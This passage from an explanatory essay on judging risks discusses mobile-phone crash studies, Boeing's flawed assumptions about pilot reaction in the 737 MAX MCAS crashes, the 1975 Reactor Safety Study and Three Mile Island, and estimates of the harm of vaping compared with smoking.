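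Errors in the recorded time of a crash could also inflate the fourfold estimate, because a call for help made afterwards could be counted as one made before the crash. Redelmeier and Tibshirani knew the exact time for only 231 of their 699 collisions. But the relative risk was 4.0 for those and 4.5 for the rest, so timing errors probably explain little of the estimated increase in risk.

The studies also count different events. Crashes are rare, so camera studies rely mostly on near-misses and smaller incidents, whereas everyone in the Perth study had gone to hospital. *Risk of Accidents or Chronic Disorders From Improper Use of Mobile Phones* instead pools studies that compare phone users with non-users. It gives users an accident risk 1.55 times that of non-users, but this average includes time when users were not on the phone.

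A fourfold risk should also have visibly increased total crashes. McEvoy and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 5% of US drivers were holding a phone to talk at any given moment. Quadrupling those drivers' risk would have added about 15% to the country's crashes, unless they compensated in other ways. Safer cars and roads could have hidden an increase of that size, but the lack of a visible rise is a reason to suspect that four is too high for conversation alone.

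The experiments are fairly good evidence that passengers can adjust to the road in a way callers can't. They don't show how many crashes this prevents, because drivers can partly protect themselves by choosing when to talk. A hands-free call is probably more dangerous than talking to an attentive adult passenger when the road suddenly becomes difficult, but there may be little difference on an empty motorway.

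### A fault that pilots were supposed to recognise

Aircraft engineers must write down such assumptions about human reactions. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s. These engines tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

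*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the original version of MCAS. The system pushed the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps in and a sensor indicated that the plane's angle to the oncoming air was too steep. The plane had two of these sensors, but a high reading from one was enough. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

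Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS did this by mistake. It compared the failure to a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the stabiliser moves without a command from the pilots. Pilots are trained to respond to this fault by holding the control column firmly, switching off the autopilot, flipping two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

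In the assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice an MCAS failure from the changing flight path, the heavier column or the wheel beside them that turns when the stabiliser moves. It also assumed that they would correct the problem at once, without exceptional skill or strength, and would treat continuous stabiliser movement as a runaway stabiliser. According to CBS News, Boeing expected a response in about four seconds. These assumptions, which engineers used for all Boeing models, were consistent with FAA guidance.

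On that basis, Boeing rated the failure "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection engineers must build in, so the assumed pilot reaction also affected the design. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* identifies the four-second response as one reason for the lower rating.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator but left out much of what a faulty sensor would do. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without feeding in a false sensor reading. A false reading would also have set off speed and altitude warnings and the "stick shaker", a device that rattles the control column when the aircraft seems about to stall. The test therefore gave pilots one clear problem rather than the several they would face at once in flight.

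Boeing had also seen an earlier sign of trouble in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". Fortune (2020) quotes an employee's email from that November: "The reaction time was long". CBS News reports that the result appeared in six internal documents over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers.

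### Three flights with a faulty sensor

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the stick shaker started just after take-off and continued for about 96 minutes. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat told the captain that the aircraft was diving. After MCAS had pushed the nose down three times, the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabiliser and cut the power to its motor. When he later restored the power, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he cut it again. The aircraft landed safely in Jakarta.

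So the assumed safeguard worked on this flight, but it took far longer than four seconds. By KNKT's timings, the captain stopped MCAS more than two minutes after he radioed air traffic control about an instrument failure. He also misidentified the cause, writing in his report to the airline that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser, was running in the wrong direction.

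The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew responded to each push with the switches on their control wheels, but they did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

MCAS made a runaway stabiliser harder to recognise because it moved the stabiliser intermittently. It stopped whenever the pilots corrected it and started again a few seconds later, so a crew could reasonably believe that their corrections were working. Boeing had also not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and Indonesian investigators said this omission made it harder for crews to respond (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

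In November 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add to the flight manual the symptoms of a false sensor reading and an instruction to cut power to the stabiliser motor and leave it off. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, and one sensor soon read 59 degrees higher than the other. After MCAS had pushed the nose down twice, the crew discussed the cut-off switches and, judging from the flight data, apparently used them. But the stabiliser was still tilted, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data include two brief nose-up commands, so the motor was evidently on again. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

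The two crashes killed 346 people. The NTSB concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian crash is especially strong evidence against those assumptions because that crew apparently identified the right switches and still lost control.

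### Training and maintenance

Boeing's assumptions were one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors and concluded that none would have caused the accident alone. Poor pilot training was among them, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators thought the airline should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs.

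The captain who landed safely on 28 October reported the speed and altitude warnings, but did not mention the stick shaker or the cut-off switches. A fuller report might have led engineers to ground the aircraft, and might have saved the next crew.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, accuses Boeing and the FAA of being too quick to blame the Lion Air pilots. The NTSB's chairman, quoted in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, stressed that the NTSB's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The report therefore cannot settle how much blame the Lion Air pilots deserve.

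A better-trained crew could well have saved either aircraft, and better maintenance could well have prevented the first crash, but the comparison with a runaway stabiliser was still misleading. Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would not need exceptional skill to respond correctly, and airlines everywhere would fly the aircraft with crews of varying ability. If recovery depended on an unusually good crew, or on a third pilot in the cockpit, Boeing should have counted the crew's response as a weaker safeguard.

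### Testing the reaction

A risk can depend heavily on how reliably people react. Suppose a faulty sensor triggers software like MCAS once in a million flights. If crews fail to recover one time in a thousand, the fault destroys one aircraft in a billion flights. If they fail half the time, it destroys one in two million, which is 500 times as many, even though the sensor is just as reliable.

An engineer who relies on such a reaction should therefore state who will react, what they will notice and how long they have, and then test those assumptions with the new hazard. The experiment with warning tones did this for phones by giving callers a cue they normally lack and measuring the effect on their driving. For the 737 MAX, a similar test would have given ordinary airline crews a false sensor reading in a simulator, with all the resulting alarms and no hint about the cause. The NTSB recommended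 that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure might produce, and that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002.

Designers can also rely less on the pilots' reaction. Boeing (2019) described a revised MCAS that acts only if both sensors agree, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can overcome by pulling on the control column.

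## Nuclear reactors and meteorites: comparing rare disasters

Reactor disasters are too rare for anyone to work out their probability by counting past ones. Estimates instead rely on thousands of assumptions about pumps, valves and operators, whereas Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS relied on one, about how quickly pilots would react. In 1975 the US government published an estimate for reactors in the same charts and tables as the risks of plane crashes, hurricanes and meteorites.

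A reactor is dangerous because its fuel contains a large amount of radioactive material. This material keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the fuel melts if the cooling fails. The public is in danger only if radioactive material then escapes from the containment building, a nearly leaktight structure around the reactor.

An official US study in 1957 found that a worst-case nuclear accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know it exactly. An update in 1965 found worse consequences because reactors had grown larger. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published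 by the present regulator, reports that a contractor then put the probability of a catastrophe between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission never published the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see it in 1970, the commission refused and promised a new study.

### How to calculate the odds of a core melt

The new study was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people who worked on it for three years. US plants of the types they studied had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record ruled out only rates above about one melt in 67 reactor-years, so the team had to calculate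 a more precise estimate.

The Reactor Safety Study used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with a failed safety system and traces back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could have caused it. Engineers often have records of how frequently a pump or valve fails, so they can use those rates to estimate the failure rate of a whole system that has never failed.

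Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the fuel then melts only if two emergency pumps both fail. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, the chance of a melt is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per reactor-year

Now suppose that a single maintenance mistake disables both pumps one time in 1,000. The pumps then fail together about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and a melt is about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Its rate is much harder to estimate than the failure rate of one pump, and can have a larger effect on the risk of a melt.

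The team added up all the paths to a core melt and got a probability of about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 each year. They then considered 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population. The most likely core melt would kill nobody outside the plant, and the worst would kill 3,300 people.

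### The comparison with meteorites

The study's summary set these results beside other disasters in the United States:

| | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |
| 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1 million years |

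The popular claim that a reactor disaster is less likely than a deadly meteorite goes further than the table, in which the two are equally likely. (A single reactor would be a hundred times less likely than a meteorite to cause such a disaster, but nobody was proposing to build just one.)

The reactor figures also count only people who would die within about a year. The study separately estimated the cancers that radiation causes decades later. For an accident with odds of one in a million per reactor-year, it predicted fewer than 10 early deaths but about 170 cancers a year, mostly over the following few decades, or several thousand in all. The summary left out delayed deaths because, according to a footnote, matching data for other disasters were unavailable. The summary also notes that 170 extra cancers a year would be hard to notice among 10 million people who would normally have 17,000.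 Both points are fair, but the comparison still omitted most of the people the study expected a large accident to harm.

The summary explicitly left society to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The regulator was less careful in its press release, announcing that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the regulator appointed seven experts to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that event trees and fault trees were sound methods that the regulator should use more, but that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainty. The study's summary had put the possible error in its probabilities at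 a factor of five either way.

Lewis and colleagues blamed limited data, statistical errors and the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures. They also doubted that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little risk as the study claimed. Other errors led the study to overstate the risk. It gave operators little credit for improvising, although workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had made emergency repairs to shut down their reactors safely after a fire in 1975. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study had probably overstated the risk, and that any understatement would be by a factor of less than four.

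The reviewers criticized the summary most harshly. They called it a poor description of the report and said it "has lent itself to misuse in the discussion of reactor risks". On 18 January 1979, Hendrie (1979), the regulator's chairman, sent Congress a statement withdrawing any past endorsement of the summary. The regulator also said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, though it supported wider use of the study's methods.

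### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The main pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps failed because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean it had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours. As with the 737 MAX, the safeguard depended on people who had misleading instruments.

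Rasmussen's team had anticipated part of this. Engineers had worried most about large pipe breaks, but the team found that small leaks were a bigger source of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the regulator's research and rules did not adequately reflect this finding. Rasmussen's team also correctly predicted that the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material after a melt of this kind.

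But the study's fault trees did not include operators misreading an instrument and turning off pumps they needed. Bartel points out that the study analysed a different manufacturer's reactor, so its accident sequences don't correspond exactly to those at Three Mile Island.

If core melts occurred once in 20,000 reactor-years, as estimated, there was only about a 2.5% chance of one in the first 500. US plants had probably accumulated about that many reactor-years by 1979, when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. The accident was therefore evidence that the estimated rate was too low, but a single event could also have been bad luck.

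### Predicted and observed core melts

Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core-melt accidents in 14,766 reactor-years of nuclear power worldwide up to the end of 2011: Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). This rate of one accident per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, is more than five times the rate calculated in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

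The count depends on several choices. Rose and Sweeting left out military and experimental reactors, and they counted Fukushima once because the same earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns there. Counting each reactor separately would raise the rate to about one in 2,500. Their most debatable choice was to assume that every reactor has the same chance of a meltdown in every year.

WASH-1400 covered only two types of US reactor, pressurised-water and boiling-water. The reactors at Dumfries and Chernobyl were other types, so those accidents cannot show that its estimate was wrong. The table below gives the result for narrower groups. Its second row assumes that the two types in the study account for 11,000 of the world's reactor-years.

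| Reactors included | Core melts | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many melts if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 | 0.7% |
| The two types in the study, worldwide | 2 | 11,000 | 1 in 5,500 | 11% |
| US reactors | 1 | 3,731 | 1 in 3,700 | 17% |

The estimate of one in 20,000 is almost certainly too low for reactors worldwide, but chance could explain the difference for the reactors the study was about.

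There are good reasons not to pool different designs. Later engineering studies of particular German and US reactors gave melt rates from 4 to 340 in a million per year, so one average may describe few of them. Reactors may also have become safer. Rose and Sweeting found that incidents of all kinds fell from about 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, although the shorter of their two accident lists showed no clear improvement after the first few years.

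But splitting reactors into smaller groups can go too far. Every accident has something unusual about it, such as a Soviet design or a site exposed to tsunamis. If analysts exclude each accident for that reason after it happens, they will always be left with a group of reactors that has never had one. They should choose the group before they know which reactors have accidents, as Rasmussen's team in effect did by limiting their study to two types of reactor.

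Other estimates also put the observed rate above the predicted one. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) starts from a more pessimistic rate of one melt in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, about one melt would be expected so far, but the paper counts three to five. The paper finds a larger gap for major releases of radioactive material, with 0.1 expected and at least two observed.

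Costs are even harder to predict from past averages. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) covers 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, and Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage in dollars. The losses added up in 2010 would have come to less than half of the total a year later.

### When the averages are equal

The study's predictions about deaths are much harder to check than its melt rate. It put the chance of an accident that quickly kills 10 or more people at one in 3 million per reactor-year. No US power reactor has had such an accident, but 3,731 reactor-years without one only rule out a rate above about one in 1,200. Confirming the study's figure would take about 9 million reactor-years without such an accident, or 20,000 years of operating the world's 443 reactors.

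A simpler case shows why a quiet record is so weak here. Suppose one hazard kills one person every year, and another kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years. Both kill one person a year on average. Fifty years of records will show 50 deaths from the first hazard, but the chance that they show none from the second is:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰ = 99.5%

The records would look much the same if the second hazard were far more dangerous:

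| Disaster that kills 10,000 people happens once in | Average deaths per year | Chance that 50 years of records show nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 years | 10 | 95.1% |
| 100 years | 100 | 60.5% |

So even if the second hazard is a hundred times deadlier than the experts believe, 50 quiet years are more likely than not.

Two hazards that kill the same average number of people per year can also differ in how much they disrupt a community and how easily people can learn to prevent them. A hazard that kills somebody every year gives people a new chance each year to find the cause and fix it. A disaster that kills 10,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and empty a town, and people can first learn from it only after those deaths. On the other hand, someone equally exposed to both hazards is equally likely to die from either, and a government that spends more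 on preventing deaths from rare disasters may save fewer lives. Which hazard is worse depends partly on values, so comparing average deaths can't settle it.

### Calculated risks and counted risks

The summary's rate for plane crashes that kill 100 people came from actual crashes, while its rates for reactors and meteorites came from calculations. A few decades of weather records would expose a tenfold overestimate of the time between hurricanes, but the same error for reactor accidents that kill 1,000 people could go undetected for millennia.

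A calculated probability also leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is wrong. Suppose engineers calculate that an accident has a one-in-a-million chance each year, but there is a one-in-ten chance that they have missed something and the true figure is one in 10,000. The overall probability is then:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 92,000

That is 11 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The lower the calculated probability, the more this possibility matters. Officials at India's nuclear power company have put the rate of core damage at the Kudankulam reactors at one in 10 million per reactor-year, a figure that even a small chance of an overlooked failure would far exceed.

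A chart that combines calculated risks with observed ones should therefore label each kind and show the limit that experience alone supports. For US core melts in 1975, it would have shown both the calculated rate of one in 20,000 and the upper limit of one in 67. The summary did mention that some of its figures were calculated, and gave error factors in notes under the charts, but those factors were too small. In 1979 the regulator told its staff not to compare nuclear risks with others using the study's overall results unless they also showed the wide uncertainty, and to acknowledge how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can establish. Hendrie enclosed this instruction with the statement to Congress.

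### Nuclear power and coal

When deciding whether to build a reactor, it is more useful to compare its risks with those of the alternatives than with those of meteorites. In the 1970s the usual alternative to a nuclear plant was a coal plant, and Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government also assess the risks of other ways of making electricity. The comparison with coal strongly favours nuclear power.

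In *The Lancet* in 2007, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, almost all from air pollution, and that nuclear power caused fewer than 0.1. A large reactor that runs 80% of the time produces about 7 terawatt-hours a year. At that rate, generating the same electricity from coal would kill about 170 people a year.

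The conclusion holds under much more pessimistic assumptions about reactors. Suppose the core melts once in 3,700 years, as in the pooled world record, and every melt eventually kills 10,000 people. The reactor would then cause an average of 2.7 deaths a year. For the reactor to be as deadly as coal, the average melt would have to kill more than 600,000 people. Markandya and Wilkinson's figure for coal is uncertain by about a factor of four either way, but even at the low end coal would kill about 16 times as many people as the reactor. Coal deaths are also calculated, from the statistical link between air pollution and mortality, because death certificates don't list power stations as a cause. But researchers can check that link against the health of millions of people every year, which they cannot do for a reactor disaster.

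People who feared nuclear power also relied on misleading comparisons. Some compared reactors to atomic bombs, but only about 3% to 5% of the uranium in reactor fuel is the type that bombs require, and according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study, the fuel cannot explode like a bomb. Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said opponents had come to believe that every core melt would contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on anybody's physical health, and that the main harm to health was mental stress. Replacing a reactor with a coal plant in response to that accident probably caused more deaths than it prevented.

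The size of the reactor's advantage is specific to coal. Markandya and Wilkinson put the toll from gas at about 3 deaths per terawatt-hour, so under the same pessimistic assumptions about core melts, a gas plant would be only about seven times as deadly as the reactor. A reactor accident can also do harm besides killing people. The 1975 study predicted that the largest release might force people to leave 290 square miles of land, which a coal plant's smoke does not do.

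## Less harmful than smoking: added harm and acceptable harm

A nuclear plant spares people a coal plant's smoke only if it replaces the coal plant. If a country runs both, the nuclear plant adds its own risk to the harm from the smoke. E-cigarettes raise the same issue. They heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a mist that the user inhales. No tobacco burns, so vaping is very probably much less harmful than smoking. A smoker who switches replaces a large harm with a smaller one, but someone who would otherwise have used neither takes on a new harm.

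### Where "95% less harmful" came from

The best-known comparison comes from a press release that Public Health England, the government's health agency, issued in August 2015, *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*. The 95% figure comes from a two-day workshop in London in July 2013. Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014) describe in *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* how they scored 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, on 14 kinds of harm. Seven were harms to the user, such as disease and dependence, and seven were harms to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost.

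For each kind of harm, the experts gave the worst product 100 points and scored the others in proportion. They then weighted each kind of harm by how much they thought the gap between the best and worst products mattered. If dependence carried a tenth of the total weight, for example, a product that scored 50 for dependence would add 5 points to its total. Cigarettes scored 99.6 in total, small cigars 67, snus (a Swedish oral tobacco) 5, e-cigarettes 4 and nicotine replacement products such as patches about 2.

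These totals mix harm per user with the number of users, because the experts allowed for worldwide use when scoring harms to others but not harms to users. Few people vaped in 2013, so e-cigarettes would have scored low on harms to others regardless of the harm per user. *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) later explained that Public Health England had based its figure on harm to users alone. Those harms carried 67 of the 100 points and accounted for nearly all of the e-cigarettes' score of 4, which makes vaping about 6% as harmful to the user as smoking.

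The medical journal *The Lancet* objected within days. O'Dowd (2015), in *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*, reports that the journal said the figure rested on an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation". The editorial, *Public Health England's evidence-based confusion*, criticised the agency for leaving out the 2014 paper's caveats that the experts had no hard evidence on most of the harms of most products and that the organisers had no formal criterion for choosing the experts. One of the experts had advised an e-cigarette distributor, and the editors of the journal that published the scores noted that another was connected with a company linked to British American Tobacco.

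Nutt and colleagues replied that their funders took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies, and that the experts had to defend their scores to one another. They also argued that the missing evidence mostly concerned other products, since the harms of cigarettes were well documented and people had bought millions of e-cigarettes since 2006 with little sign of serious harm. The e-cigarette record is good evidence against harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence about cancer, which smoking usually causes only after decades.

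Public Health England's *E-cigarettes* (2015), a blog post responding to the controversy, gave a separate reason to think the risk is low. Most of the harmful chemicals in cigarette smoke are absent from e-cigarette vapour, and the rest are mostly at less than 5% of their level in smoke. This supports the claim that vaping is much less harmful than smoking, but it cannot show whether vaping does 2%, 5% or 15% as much harm, because a chemical's concentration is not a measure of the disease it causes. The products have also changed. VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid* reports an editorial in which Thomas Eissenberg and other researchers argue that an estimate from 2013 no longer applies to today's devices and liquids.

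Even if the figure is right, 5% of the harm of smoking is a lot. According to Public Health England's post, smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers. If vaping carried 5% of that risk, it would kill one in 40 lifelong vapers. The agency acknowledged that a risk of this size would be a large reduction for smokers but a "very sizeable increase" for everyone else.

### Toxic exposure, quitting and new users

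More recent studies measure what gets into people's bodies. *Biomarkers of Toxicant Exposure among Youth* compares young people in Canada, England and the United States who only vaped, only smoked, did both or did neither. Those who only vaped had much less exposure than smokers to four toxic substances, including acrolein and a cancer-causing chemical found in tobacco, and did not differ significantly from those who did neither. They had more of a marker for toluene, a solvent, than those who did neither, but also more than those who did both, which makes it doubtful that vaping was the cause.

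The difference between vaping and smoking is smaller for nicotine exposure. In *Nicotine Exposure From Smoking Tobacco and Vaping Among Adolescents*, adolescents who only vaped had an average of 3.10 units of nicotine by-products in their urine, compared with 3.78 for those who only smoked and 0.19 for those who did neither. Switching to vaping may therefore do little to reduce dependence, even if it removes most of the toxic exposure.

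A review of the evidence for the English government (Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, 2022) concluded that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking in the short and medium term. It found few studies of people who had vaped for more than a year.

E-cigarettes also help some smokers quit. The latest review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* reports that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit will stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement and 5 of every 100 who have no help or only counselling. Cochrane is confident about the advantage over nicotine replacement but less sure about the comparison with no help or only counselling, because participants knew which treatment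 they were getting. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) quotes a pharmacist who cautions that the results don't show vaping to be better than a patch combined with a faster-acting nicotine product and counselling.

In 2015, almost all British vapers were smokers or ex-smokers. Most still are, but more people who never smoked have started. *Vaping among adults in England who have never regularly smoked* (2024) found that an average of 0.5% of these adults vaped from 2016 to 2020, rising to 3.5% by April 2024. Among 18-year-olds who had never regularly smoked, the figure reached 19%. *Trends in vaping in England* (Buss, Kock and colleagues, 2026) puts the latest figure for all never-smokers at about 4%. *Use of vapes and other novel tobacco and nicotine products among adults* (2026), by the British anti-smoking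 charity ASH, puts it at only 1.5%, or about 400,000 people. The surveys use different samples and questions.

### The 2019 lung injuries

In the summer of 2019, American hospitals began to admit vapers with severe lung injuries. *Outbreak of Lung Injury* (2020), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, records 2,807 cases that led to hospitalization or death by February 2020, including 68 deaths. Anyone who treated these cases as evidence about all vaping would conclude that e-cigarettes can kill within months.

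But 82% of the patients whose drug use the CDC knew said they had vaped products containing THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Most of the THC users who named a source had bought only from friends, dealers or other informal suppliers. Some suppliers had diluted the THC with vitamin E acetate, an oily additive that is normally harmless on the skin or in food. Researchers found it in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and none of 99 healthy people, some of whom vaped nicotine.

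The 14% of patients who reported using only nicotine are weaker evidence against nicotine products than they seem. TechYes (2019) reports that nine of the 11 tested patients who said they had not used THC had detectable THC in their samples. If the same proportion of the patients who reported using only nicotine had also used THC, only 2% or 3% of all patients would have used nicotine alone, though 11 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

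The timing also suggests that ordinary nicotine e-cigarettes did not cause the outbreak. Millions of people had used them for years beforehand, whereas cases rose sharply in August 2019, peaked in September and then fell. In Minnesota, THC products from 2018 contained no vitamin E acetate, but products from 2019 did. The CDC could not rule out other chemicals in some cases, so some nicotine liquids may have contributed. The outbreak is good evidence that contaminated vapes can kill, but a poor basis for judging the risk of regulated nicotine products.

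### When switching outweighs new use

Count the harm of smoking as 1 per person and the harm of vaping as *r*. If *S* smokers switch completely, each avoids 1 − *r*. If *N* people start vaping who would otherwise have used neither product, each adds *r*. Total harm falls when

*N* × *r* < *S* × (1 − *r*), or *N*/*S* < (1 − *r*)/*r*

If *r* is 0.05, the limit is 19, so vaping reduces total harm as long as fewer than 19 people start vaping for each smoker who switches. If *r* is 0.3, the limit is only 2.3. The higher value is pessimistic but not absurd. Comparisons of a few toxic chemicals in vapers' and smokers' bodies have produced estimates of about a third, though they probably overstate the harm of vaping because they leave out many other toxic chemicals in smoke.

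Surveys give a rough idea of the actual ratio of switchers to new users, if we count vapers who used to smoke as switchers and vapers who never smoked as new users. ASH counts 3.3 million vapers in Britain who used to smoke. The US figures come from CDC's *Percentage Distribution of Cigarette Smoking Status Among Current Adult E-Cigarette Users* (2023). The last column shows how harmful vaping would have to be, compared with smoking, for the harm to new users to equal the harm switchers avoid.

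| Vapers | Never-smokers per ex-smoker | Break-even value of *r* |
|---|---|---|
| British adults, 2026 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| British adults, if 4% of never-smokers vape | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| US adults, 2021 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| US adults aged 18 to 24, 2021 | 2.75 | 0.27 |

On these figures, vaping reduces total harm among adults in both countries even if *r* is 0.3. Among young American adults, it reduces harm if *r* is 0.05 but increases it if *r* is 0.3.

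However, a survey of current vapers can't show what they would have done without e-cigarettes. In the Cochrane figures, 5 of every 100 smokers quit with little or no help, compared with 8 to 10 of every 100 who used e-cigarettes, so at least half of the successful quitters would probably have quit anyway. If they go on vaping, they have added a harm. If this is true of exactly half the switchers, the limit on *N*/*S* falls to (0.5 − *r*)/*r*, which is 9 if *r* is 0.05 and 0.67 if *r* is 0.3. The US ratio of 0.75 is now slightly over the limit if *r* is 0.3.

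Some new users would have smoked if they couldn't vape, and for them vaping reduces harm. If *r*, the harm of vaping relative to smoking, is 0.05, vaping by people who never smoked reduces total harm as long as more than one in 20 of them would otherwise have become lifelong smokers. But if vaping leads somebody to take up smoking, that person adds as much harm as 20 people who only vape. Eissenberg and the other critics cite evidence that vapers are more likely to smoke later. This may be partly because the same kinds of people try both.

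The formula also leaves out:

- People who vape and still smoke. In Britain they number 1.7 million, and how much they benefit depends on how far they cut down.
- People who use e-cigarettes to quit and then stop vaping too. ASH estimates that 780,000 Britons have done this in the last five years, and they gain more than the formula allows.
- Age. A smoker who switches at 60 has already done much of the damage, whereas someone who starts vaping at 18 may have decades of exposure ahead.
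- Harm to bystanders.

We can check the calculation against national trends. According to ASH, the share of British adults who smoke fell from 18% in 2013 to 11% in 2026, while the share who vape rose from 3% to 10%. The share who do either was 18% in both years. This pattern suggests that vaping replaced smoking, but smoking had been declining for decades before e-cigarettes arrived. If it would have fallen to 11% without them, much of the vaping added to smoking rather than replacing it. The trials make it likely that e-cigarettes caused at least part of the fall.

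The calculation is of marginal risk, which analysts of AI models also try to estimate. It requires evidence about what people would otherwise have done, which measurements of smoke or vapour cannot provide.

### Which risks people accept

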